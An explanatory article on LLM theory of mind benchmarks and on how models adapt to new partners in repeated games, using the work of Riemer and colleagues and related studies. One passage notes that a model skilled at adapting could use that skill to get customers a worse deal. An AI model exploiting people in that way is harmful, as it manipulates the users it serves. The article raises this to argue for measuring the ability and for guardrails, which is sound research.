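# Theory of mind benchmarks and how large language models adapt to new partners

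## What do theory of mind tests ask, and what is adapting to a partner?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or will do, and to use that knowledge. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists have since developed many tests for it, mostly for children. Researchers now give the same kinds of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Usually the model reads a short story and answers a question about what a character believes. Recent models score well on many of these tests, but researchers disagree about whether a good score helps predict how a model will behave towards a person or program it has just met.

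### The Sally-Anne task

The classic test comes from a 1985 study of autism by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. A child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne hides the marble in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket. The child knows that the marble is in the box, so they must set that knowledge aside and reason from what Sally saw. In the original study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis answered correctly, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. Children under four usually say the box.

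Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and the test depends on the belief being false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of Sally's mind could pass by saying where the marble is. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives two general conditions for a valid test, both taken from earlier psychological work. The mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be enough to get the answer right. The second condition has been very hard to guarantee with language models.

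In the closely related unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and then has to say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find.

### From dolls to multiple choice

Both tasks turn easily into text. The first computer versions, which *MuSeToM* (2026) dates to 2017–2019, posed questions about artificially generated false-belief stories. Later ones added richer plots, emotions, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. The format has stayed much the same, and Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, write it down formally. There is a story $S$, a question $Q$ and a set of options $O = \{o_1, \ldots, o_k\}$, of which one is correct. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability:

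$$o^* = \arg\max_{o_i \in O} P(o_i \mid S, Q)$$

The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which $o^*$ is the correct option. The test is static, meaning that the text is fixed and the model's answers do not affect what happens next.

In an early result that drew wide attention, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how the claims drawn from such results grew stronger. Passing the Sally-Anne task was taken to show an ability to attribute false beliefs, and that ability was then taken to show a theory of mind. They compare this with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it has a red dot on its forehead, sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could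 program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

By 2024 the tests had become much broader. ToMBench, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *T@MBENCH*, has 2,860 questions covering 8 tasks and 31 abilities, from spotting sarcasm to noticing a social blunder. The best GPT-4 version averaged 75.3% across the eight tasks, compared with 85.4% for a group of 20 graduate students. GPT-4 beat the students on the false-belief questions, but Chen and colleagues gave this result little weight because those stories follow a strict template and models had probably seen many like them in training.

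The more recent *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on 8,513 questions of 46 types, in Chinese and English. In one story, Xiaogang finds a handbag labelled "cabbage", opens it, finds a hat, closes it and puts it back. Xiaoming then comes in and sees the bag. What does Xiaoming expect to find inside? The options are a ruler, a cabbage, a compass and a hat, and the answer is the cabbage. A harder question is what Xiaoming thinks Xiaogang expects to find. The answer is again the cabbage, because Xiaoming doesn't know that anyone has opened the bag.

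Models of the Llama-2 generation, from 2023, got 45–55% of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, among the strongest models in late 2025, got more than 80%. On the question types that Tong and colleagues took from existing tests, accuracy is mostly between 90% and 100%, so those types can no longer separate good models from very good ones. GPT-5 also did well in a false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), giving a probability of about 100% to the container where the character would wrongly look.

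Models were weakest on CogToM's perception questions, which are about what someone on the other side of a table can see. Median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These scores may understate what the models can do, because the instructions told them to output a letter with no reasoning, and many people would want pencil and paper to rotate a table of objects in their heads. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the questions, which human annotators then checked, so its score is not quite comparable with those of the other models.

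### What the critics object to

A common complaint is contamination, meaning that the test may be in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between a model that has seen the test questions, or near copies, and one that has seen so many questions of the same type that the next one needs little thought. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says GPT-4 probably trained on the older theory of mind sets. Another complaint is that surface cues reveal the answer. For example, if someone always leaves the room before the object moves, "the first place" is a safe answer to every question.

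The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she believes it holds chocolate. When Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, the model still put a 95% probability on Sam believing it was full of chocolate. When the story said that Sam cannot read, the model put the probability at 98%. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traced much of the trouble with transparent containers to a missing common-sense inference, that someone who sees a clear container knows what is in it. Newer models do much better. de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, and GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini passed most of them. These models still mostly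 failed when someone had moved an object between see-through containers, or from the top of one container to the top of another, where the returning character could see the object's new location.

Better test-writing can, in principle, deal with both of these problems. But even if someone wrote ten thousand new stories with no giveaway patterns and kept them off the internet, a model taking that test would still only be picking lettered answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), mostly at IBM Research, make this complaint in *Position*, whose full title calls theory of mind benchmarks "broken" for large language models. As far as they know, the studies that credit models with human-level theory of mind all rest on passive question answering, in which the model never has to interact with anyone. Gong and colleagues describe this as the difference between a third-person observer and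 an active participant, and Tong and colleagues list static scenes among the limitations of their own test.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) lists several versions of the classic tasks in which the child has to act rather than just watch. In one, from 1999, a character gives hints about where a reward is, and the child must ignore the hints when the character could not know. In another, an experimenter struggles with a box, and the child has to help them get a toy, for instance by unlocking one of two boxes. A child who misreads the other person's beliefs does the wrong thing. Most tests for language models are based on the version in which the child is a spectator.

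### Short answers or full workings

A few terms from game theory help describe what is missing, and a simple example can introduce them. Suppose two people use the same assistant for maths questions. Ana wants only the result, while Ben wants every step. Each asks 20 questions, and the assistant replies to each question with either a short answer or the full working. The user accepts or rejects each reply, and the assistant earns one point for each one accepted.

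Ana and Ben are the assistant's *partners*. A partner is any person or program whose actions affect the model's results, whether a collaborator or an opponent. A *new* partner is one whose habits the model did not train with and has not been told about. This is a *repeated game* because the same kind of choice recurs with the same points at stake, and both sides can see what happened before. A game in this sense need not have a loser.

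A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does given what it has seen so far. Riemer and colleagues write it as $a_t \sim \pi(h_t)$: at step $t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi$ that depends on the history $h_t$, which records its past observations, actions and rewards. Ana has a policy too, and a very simple one: accept if short, otherwise reject. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most against that partner. Leaving out the starting situation, which is the same every time here, it is

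$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi^{\text{partner}}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps, in this case 20. The partner's policy sits inside the formula, so the best response to Ana and the best response to Ben can be quite different things. They are:

| Assistant's policy | Points with Ana | Points with Ben |
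|---|---|---|
| Always short | 20 | 0 |
| Always full working | 0 | 20 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 on average | 10 on average |
| Start short, switch after a rejection | 20 | 19 |

"Always short" is a best response to Ana but the worst possible policy for Ben. The policy that switches after a rejection does well with both, losing only one point with Ben because the assistant first has to find out what he wants. If every user were like Ana, the two policies would score the same, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the assistant adapts to its users.

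Real partners also react to the answers they get. Ben might put up with two bare answers and then ask someone else. If he does, an early mistake loses far more than one point. The formula therefore adds up rewards over the whole interaction instead of treating each answer separately.

A static test of the same case would describe Ben's complaints and have the model choose whether he wants (A) shorter answers or (B) more working. A model could correctly choose B every time and still send him another one-line answer. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what a partner will do, from *functional* theory of mind, acting well given how that partner behaves.

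### Why the adapting happens in context

An assistant could learn Ben's taste in two ways. Its developer could train it further on Ben's conversations, which would change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Or the assistant could learn from the current conversation. A language model produces each reply from the text it is given, and by the third question that text includes Ben rejecting two short answers. Changing behaviour in response to the interaction so far, without changing the weights, is called *in-context adaptation*.

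In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their action policy. For Riemer and colleagues, however, a policy is a rule over whole histories, and an agent can adapt to a partner without changing this rule. For example, an agent that follows the fixed rule "start short, switch after a rejection" treats Ana and Ben differently because their histories differ.

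Deployed models mostly have to adapt in context, which needs only the record of the conversation. Continuing to train a large model for each user takes a great deal of computing, as Riemer and colleagues point out, and the developer would then have to keep and run a separate version for everyone. Models that work with other programs also mostly have to adapt in context, because a partner may appear for only one task.

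Many assistants also keep notes between conversations. The code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, and it can add a line saying that Ben likes to see the working. The weights don't change, so this is still adaptation in context. But a model that starts with that line already has information about Ben, so for testing purposes he is no longer a new partner.

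## Why can a model predict its partner and still act badly?

Most theory of mind tests measure only the literal kind, and Riemer and colleagues think that this omission matters far more for language models than for people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before letting a model act on its own, developers want to know whether it will choose actions that suit the partner it is dealing with.
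2. Theory of mind tests measure how well the model predicts or describes other people.
3. A good prediction helps only if the model uses it when choosing what to do.
4. Testers can usually assume this of people, but not of language models.
5. So a model's score on these tests says little about how it will act.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, so most of the weight falls on the fourth.

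### An assumption from human testing

If a child knows that Sally will look for her marble in the basket and wants to surprise her, the child will hide near the basket. It would be very odd to wait by the box instead, so testers assume that a person who can predict what someone will do will also use that prediction.

A model that has predicted its partner's behavior must still work out how to act on that prediction. In the party game Codenames, a player guesses which words on the table a teammate's one-word clue refers to, and a wrong guess can help the other team. A guesser may have a good idea of what the teammate means and still have to decide whether to risk guessing a last word they are unsure of. Riemer and colleagues use this game to show that a player could predict well and still have a poor strategy.

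The link between predicting a partner and acting well is weaker in language models. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues praised GPT-4's results on human theory of mind tests but noted that it lacked *process consistency*. It could give a convincing explanation of what it had done that had very little to do with how it had produced the answer. If a model's account of itself can fail to match its behaviour, its account of a partner might too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap". *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025), a paper from human-computer interaction, makes a related argument that the known limits of human theory of mind tests get worse when researchers reuse the tests on models.

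An early piece of evidence that models are inconsistent came from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*. Their test, usually written FANToM, has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that she has a golden retriever. The model reads the conversation and then answers six types of question:

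- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, in the model's own words
- the same question with two options
- which of the characters could correctly say what breed the dog is
- the same question as a yes or no for each character
- which of the characters know that Linda has a golden retriever
- the same question as a yes or no for each character.

All six depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the dog. Kim and colleagues therefore said that a model had "illusory" theory of mind if it got some right and others wrong. They also reported a strict score, which leaves out the question the model answers in its own words and counts a set only if the model gets all the others right. Graduate students scored 87.5%. GPT-4, told to think step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% when the researchers ran the same version in October. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the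 students did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions.

A strict score like this falls quickly even when a model is fairly good. A model that got each of five question types right 77% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would get all five right only about 27% of the time. But a consistent reasoner's mistakes should be related here, because someone who works out once that Kailey was away, and uses that for every question, will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

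These results are now old. De Haan and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length before answering do much better on FANToM. They attribute such gains to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind reasoning. Most scores for newer models also don't show whether the models have become consistent. For example, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM. The model got 72.2% right, but each question was marked separately.

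A bigger limitation for the argument is that FANToM compares answers with other answers, while step 4 is about answers and actions. A model could answer every question about Kailey consistently and then talk to her as if she had heard about the dog. To test for that, researchers need to measure a model's answers and its actions separately.

### Defining prediction and action

Riemer and colleagues use the superscript $i$ for the agent under test and $-i$ for everyone else, which here means a single partner. The *literal theory of mind loss* is

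$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}}(s_1, \hat{\pi}^{-i}, \pi^{-i}, T) = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1^{-i}, \ldots, a_T^{-i}),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1^{-i}, \ldots, \hat{a}_T^{-i})\big)$$

Here $s_1$ is the starting situation and $T$ is the number of steps. The partner's real policy $\pi^{-i}$ produces the actions $a_1^{-i}$ to $a_T^{-i}$. A hat marks a prediction, so $\hat{\pi}^{-i}$ is the agent's model of the partner and the $\hat{a}^{-i}$ are the actions that model predicts. $\mathbb{D}$ is any measure of the distance between the real and predicted action sequences.

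The remaining symbol, $\phi$, determines what the tester compares. If it leaves the actions as they are, $\mathbb{D}$ can be the percentage of wrong predictions, as in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. But $\phi$ can also turn the actions into something more abstract, such as the goal or belief behind them, which lets the definition cover story tests too. In the Sally-Anne task, $\phi$ would turn Sally's walk to the basket into her belief that the marble is there.

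The *functional theory of mind regret* is

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s_1, \pi^{i}, \pi^{-i}, T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{i^*} - r_t^{i}\right)$$

where $\pi^i$ is the agent's own policy, $r_t^i$ is the reward it gets at step $t$, and $r_t^{i^*}$ is the reward that the best response to this partner would have got at the same step. Regret is the total reward lost. In the earlier example of the maths assistant, the policy "start short, switch after a rejection" has a regret of 0 with Ana and 1 with Ben. Even a very good learner will usually have some regret with a new partner, because the best response is the choice of someone who knew the partner's habits from the start.

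In complicated settings, the best response may be unknown. Testers can then use total reward, which ranks agents in the same order as a comparison with the best response would, as long as all the agents face the same partner.

For both measures, lower is better and zero is perfect. The agent's prediction $\hat{\pi}^{-i}$ appears only in the first formula and its policy $\pi^i$ only in the second, so any connection between the two measures has to come from how the agent makes its choices.

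To see how much of the regret comes from bad predictions, Riemer and colleagues add a third quantity, $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}(s_1, \hat{\pi}^{-i}, \pi^{-i}, T)$. This is the regret of a simple program that knows the payoffs and always makes the best reply to whatever the model predicts. If $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$ is low and the model's own regret is high, the model played badly even though its predictions were good enough to play well.

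A gap between a model's prediction and its action has several possible causes. The model may have ignored its prediction, or it may have used the prediction but misread the payoffs. The prediction and the action also come from separate prompts, so a model that predicts Rock when asked for a prediction may not predict anything when asked for a move.

Other researchers have come up with similar checks. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compare a model's payoff with what it would have earned by making the best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs that they read from the model's internal activity. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) has a yes-or-no version:

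$$\text{consistent} \iff \hat{a} \in \mathrm{BR}(\hat{b})$$

In this formula $\hat{a}$ is the action the model chose, $\hat{b}$ is the belief it stated, and $\mathrm{BR}(\hat{b})$ is the set of actions that would earn the most if the belief were true.

A model can pass a yes-or-no check by luck, so its pass rate should be compared with chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) applies such a check to several small games and calculates how often a random action would pass. The rate is 50% in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, and 12% in Liar's Dice. A model that passed 55% of the time would therefore be barely better than chance in Kuhn poker but very consistent in Liar's Dice.

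### Always Rock

Riemer and colleagues' argument began with a simple game, in which a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always plays Rock. A win is worth +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response is to play Paper every time, which scores 100 points.

A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, so they average 0 points per round. That is 1.0 less per round than the best response, or 100 points less over the whole game.

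Now take a player who predicts the partner's move each round and makes the best reply to the prediction. The partner always plays Rock, so there are three cases:

| Prediction | Best reply to it | Result against Rock | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (correct) | Paper | +1 | 0 |
| Scissors (wrong) | Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Paper (wrong) | Scissors | −1 | 2 |

If the two wrong predictions are equally common, a wrong prediction costs 1.5 on average. A player whose predictions are 96.8% accurate is wrong 3.2% of the time, and should therefore lose

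$$0.032 \times 1.5 = 0.048$$

per round, or about 5 points in 100 rounds.

Riemer and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B predicted partners that always played the same move with 96.8% accuracy, and they calculated a $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$ of 0.048 per round. But the model's actual regret was 0.971, almost as bad as random play.

A language model can predict its partner just by continuing the pattern in the prompt, which is what its original training taught it to do. The prompt lists past rounds, and after 40 rounds in which the other player chose Rock, "Rock" is the obvious next word. The model's own moves may have no such pattern. If its earlier choices were a mixture of all three, continuing them gives another mixture. To find Paper, the model has to combine the partner's likely move with the rules about what beats what. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the basic language-modelling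 prompts in the experiment, which had the model fill in the next move without writing out any reasoning first.

Prediction is enough for some jobs. For example, a manager might ask a model how a client will react to an offer, then decide for herself what to do. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind could be sufficient in such cases, but add that most people in the manager's position would also want the model to recommend an action.

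### Is random play the right answer?

A game theorist might say the model did nothing wrong. Choosing each move a third of the time is the *Nash equilibrium* of Rock, Paper, Scissors. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so nobody can do better by changing only their own. In this game, equilibrium play also guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent. A player who always answers Rock with Paper has no such guarantee, because the partner might play Rock as a trap and then switch to Scissors. Many researchers who train several agents together treat an equilibrium as the goal.

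Riemer and colleagues reply that this standard is designed for the worst case. They accept it for a closed system in which every player is an AI. But deployed models mostly deal with people, or with other programs that play imperfectly, and a model that sticks to equilibrium play misses whatever it could have gained by responding to its partner's behavior. Against a partner that always plays Rock, equilibrium play only breaks even on average, while always playing Paper would win every round.

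The trap is also less serious than it sounds. Suppose the partner plays Rock for 50 rounds and then switches to Scissors, and the model takes ten rounds to adapt. The model is still about 40 points ahead of a random player, and it can play at random from then on. An opponent who studied how the model adapts could set better traps, so the guarantee from random play is still useful against a skilled adversary.

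Equilibrium play against such an adversary does not increase functional regret either. If the partner chooses at random, every policy averages 0, including the best response, so every policy has an expected regret of 0.

The objection is weaker still when the players want to cooperate. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can avoid colliding by both stepping to their left or both stepping to their right, and both outcomes are equilibria. Advice to "play an equilibrium" is useless to someone who doesn't know which one the other person will play, and the only way to find out is to learn something about that person.

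Game theorists are right to ask whose interests adaptation serves, because a model that adapts well to a customer could use that skill to get the customer a worse deal. Riemer and colleagues agree that people won't want this, and they support guardrails against it. They also see the risk as a reason to measure the ability, since otherwise nobody will know how far a model could exploit someone.

The choice of standard also affects how researchers score beliefs. *Instrumenting Failure* compares a model's stated belief with what it should believe about an opponent who plays the equilibrium, and the paper's belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent nobody can exploit. The move prompt doesn't describe the opponent, so a model that expected a weaker opponent when choosing its move could act sensibly and still fail the consistency check.

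### Does the definition leave out the mind?

Another objection is that functional regret only counts points and has nothing to do with minds. A lookup table that plays Paper after seeing Rock would score well, but few people would say it has a theory of mind.

Riemer and colleagues accept the description but deny that it is a problem. They use "theory of mind" to name a kind of behaviour, regardless of the method that produces it. An agent could predict a partner perfectly without representing the partner's beliefs, for instance by relying on something that always accompanies those beliefs. If the predictions are right, they say, the method makes no practical difference. They would insist on an explicit model of the partner only if some behaviour were impossible without one. They say no such behaviour exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

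This defence of the measure seems right. Ben wants to see the working, and he has no reason to care whether the assistant represents his wishes or has just learned to write more after a rejection. But the point about reinforcement learning is about what the two kinds of agent could do in principle. It doesn't show that a particular agent that did well with ten partners will do well with the eleventh. Whether good play is evidence of understanding is a separate question.

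Another problem with the objection is that the literal definition still includes mental states, through $\phi$. Riemer and colleagues reject only the idea that a good score under that definition is enough.

*DialToM* (2026) adopts the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind but uses "functional" more loosely, counting forecasts of how a conversation will develop as functional. Under the original definitions, forecasting what other people will do is literal theory of mind, however hard it is, unless the forecaster also has to act and its reward depends on the result.

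### Some prediction errors cost more than others

Even a model that always used its predictions could score well on prediction and still act badly, if its few mistakes came where a correct prediction mattered most.

This is a familiar problem in operations research, the study of how to make decisions such as planning deliveries. A delivery company might forecast the travel time on each road and then have software choose the quickest route. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) points out that developers usually train the forecasting model to minimize its errors, without considering which route the forecast will lead to.

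Suppose there are two roads, and today they take 30 and 32 minutes. One forecast says 32 and 31. It is nearly right about both, but it sends the driver down the slower road. Another says 50 and 60, which is terrible, but the driver takes the faster road. Elmachtoub and Grigas measure the quality of a forecast by the cost of the decision:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat{c}, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c)$$

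The true costs are $c$ and the predicted costs are $\hat{c}$. The decision $w^*(\hat{c})$ would be best if the prediction were true, and its true cost is $c^{\top} w^*(\hat{c})$. The loss is that cost minus the lowest possible cost, $z^*(c)$. It is 32 − 30 = 2 minutes for the first forecast and 30 − 30 = 0 for the second.

Another example has two roads and 20 data points. The travel costs follow curves, but the forecaster can only draw straight lines. Lines fitted in the usual way stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road under a range of conditions. Lines fitted to reduce the travel cost of the chosen road look nothing like the data, but they lead the driver to the right road every time. Straight lines can't match the curves everywhere, and the second method puts the errors where they don't affect the choice of road.

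*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) calls this loss "decision regret", which has the same form as $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$. Both compare the result of the decision that would be best if the prediction were true with the result of the best possible decision.

The table for always-Rock shows the effect on a small scale. A player with 96.8% accuracy loses 0.032 per round if all its wrong predictions are Scissors, and 0.064 if they are all Paper. With real partners the difference can be much larger. If Ben gives up on the assistant after its third bare answer, a model could predict 19 of his 20 reactions correctly but miss the one that ends the conversation.

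Riemer and colleagues cite this research to argue that prediction scores can mislead even when a model is perfectly consistent. Their conclusion therefore depends less on step 4. Even if future models always act on what they predict, a tester who knows only their accuracy won't know how much the errors hurt performance.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives some evidence that mistakes about a partner are not equally harmful. It studies language models playing repeated games in which each side can cooperate or defect, and finds that identifying the opponent correctly matters most when the best response is to cooperate. A mistake matters less when the best response is to defect, because the models already tend to defect when uncertain.

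## What happened when models played simple repeated games?

Most language models tested between 2023 and early 2025 adapted badly to new partners, even one that made the same move 100 times in a row. A few did well, and some of the failures have simpler explanations than a gap between what a model predicts and what it does. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

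### Ten rounds with GPT-4

Riemer and colleagues modelled their experiments on *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 kinds of two-player game, with two options per player and ten rounds per game. The models answered with a single neutral letter, F or J. All three did well in games that reward self-interest. They did worse when the players had to coordinate on an outcome that one of them liked less.

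The best-known game of that second kind is the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Each benefits only if they go together. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it coordinated with the program only every other round.

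When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read the same game as an outsider. But it didn't use the prediction when choosing its own move. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the program's move before choosing its own, a method that van Duijn and colleagues call Social Chain-of-Thought, and it began to alternate in round 6.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model playing one partner for ten rounds. The evidence for GPT-4's stubborn play is stronger, because the behavior persisted when the researchers changed the names of the options, their order and the payoffs.

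### Three games, 100 rounds

Riemer and colleagues kept this style of prompt but made the games ten times longer, so that a model's behaviour had time to settle. Before each move, the model read the rules, the payoffs and one line for every past round. Each model played at least 30 games. In most of them, the partner repeated a single action, picked at random at the start, for all 100 rounds.

One game was Rock, Paper, Scissors. Another was the Battle of the Sexes, with these payoffs (the model's points come first):

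| | Partner plays J | Partner plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays J** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Model plays F** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The last was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player earns more by defecting:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
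| **Model defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

For comparison, the researchers ran a very simple learner based on RMax, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. It keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, defined only by what both players did in the last round. The researchers don't give it the payoffs. It treats untried actions as if they will give the maximum payoff, so it tries them and then sticks with whichever worked best.

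In Rock, Paper, Scissors, RMax had a regret of 0.083 per round, or about 8 points in 100 rounds. It probably lost most of those points while trying moves to learn their results. Trying each of the three moves once loses 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 points, and doing so after each of its own three possible previous moves would lose 9. In the other two games, its regret equaled about two and a half wrong moves.

### Good predictions, random play

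The first experiment used only Rock, Paper, Scissors. Llama-2 70B, which predicted well but played almost at random, turned out to be typical:

| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMax, with a table of move counts for predictions | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
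| Llama-2 13B | 96.7% | 0.049 | 1.015 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Random play has a regret of 1.0, so only Mixtral, a 2023 model from Mistral, clearly did better than chance. It still lost more than six times as much as RMax.

The "Chat" versions of Llama-2, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse than the plain versions but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, because instruction training moves a model away from its original task of predicting the next word. But the differences in play are smaller than the margins of error, so only the drop in prediction is well supported.

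### Changing the prompt

In that first experiment, the model filled in the next move, both to predict its partner and to play its own turn. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question, Mixtral's accuracy at predicting partners that never changed their move fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When the prompt also told it to think step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, the same as guessing.

Mixtral was good at continuing a list of moves but did much worse when the researchers asked about the partner directly. This makes it seem less likely that the model in the first result understood its partner but failed to use that understanding.

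The researchers also tried the predict-first method that had helped GPT-4. Mixtral predicted the other player's move, then chose its own move after seeing that prediction in the next prompt. With the better of the two ways of getting a prediction, 92.0% of predictions were right, and playing the best reply to each would have given a regret of only 0.119. Mixtral's actual regret was 0.643. This is some of the strongest evidence for the gap between predicting a move and responding well to it, because the prompt included the prediction and asked which option was best for the model.

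The table shows the regret per round of Llama-3 70B, a stronger model from 2024, in all three games. The first two rows are calculated from the payoffs, assuming each fixed partner is equally common.

| | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.0 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| Best policy that ignores the partner | 1.0 | 3.5 (always J) | 0 (always defect) |
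| RMax | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3, plain question | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Step by step | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Step by step, with three worked examples | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| Predict first, as a question | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Told the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Told the next move and to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |

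No prompt beat RMax in any game, and a prompt that helped in one game often hurt in another. Step-by-step reasoning halved the regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors but nearly doubled it in the Battle of the Sexes. Worked examples, which showed the model how to go from "the other player has picked J every round" to a best response, helped a lot in two games but made Llama-3 worse than random in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

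Llama-3 had a regret of about 3.4 in the Battle of the Sexes with two other prompts. One used a variant of the predict-first method, and the other, called Reflexion, had the model write itself a new plan after each round. A player who always picks J has a regret of 3.5, so Llama-3 may well have kept choosing its preferred option, as GPT-4 did with the alternating program.

### Telling the model what comes next

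The most striking results in the table come from prompts that stated the partner's actual next move. The model only had to look up which of its own options had the highest payoff against that move, so perfect play would have had zero regret. Llama-3 still had higher regret than RMax, which had to learn both the payoffs and the partner's habit.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning over a long prompt, but the evidence is mixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3 did much better when they removed either the history or the payoffs. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, however, removing the history seems to have raised its regret from 0.238 to 1.275, which is worse than random play. The published label for these runs is unclear, but the accompanying discussion fits this reading. If Llama-3 failed on a short prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the partner's next move, its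 trouble was with reading the payoffs. In that case, the history probably helped because it contained rounds that the model had won and could copy.

In these runs, the model also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Many people can do this sort of lookup instantly, but a 2024 model often needed those steps.

### Did the models know they were supposed to win?

The plain prompts list the points for each outcome and ask which option the model chooses, but they don't include an instruction to get as many points as possible. A person would probably assume that this is the goal, but it is less clear that a model would, especially one trained to be helpful and agreeable.

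When Llama-3 had access to its partner's next move, telling it to maximise its points cut its regret by about a third in Rock, Paper, Scissors and by about 40% in the Battle of the Sexes. So some of its apparent failure to adapt came from prompts that didn't state the goal, but most of the regret remained. Sobotka and colleagues wrote in their 2026 prompts that every player, including the model, wants to maximise its payoff, and Llama 3.1 70B still got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play.

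The Prisoner's Dilemma has a more serious problem, which is that defecting earns more than cooperating whether the partner always cooperates (10 versus 8) or always defects (5 versus 0). A player could therefore have zero regret without ever looking at what the partner did. Regret against these partners is evidence only that the model sometimes cooperated, not that it failed to adapt.

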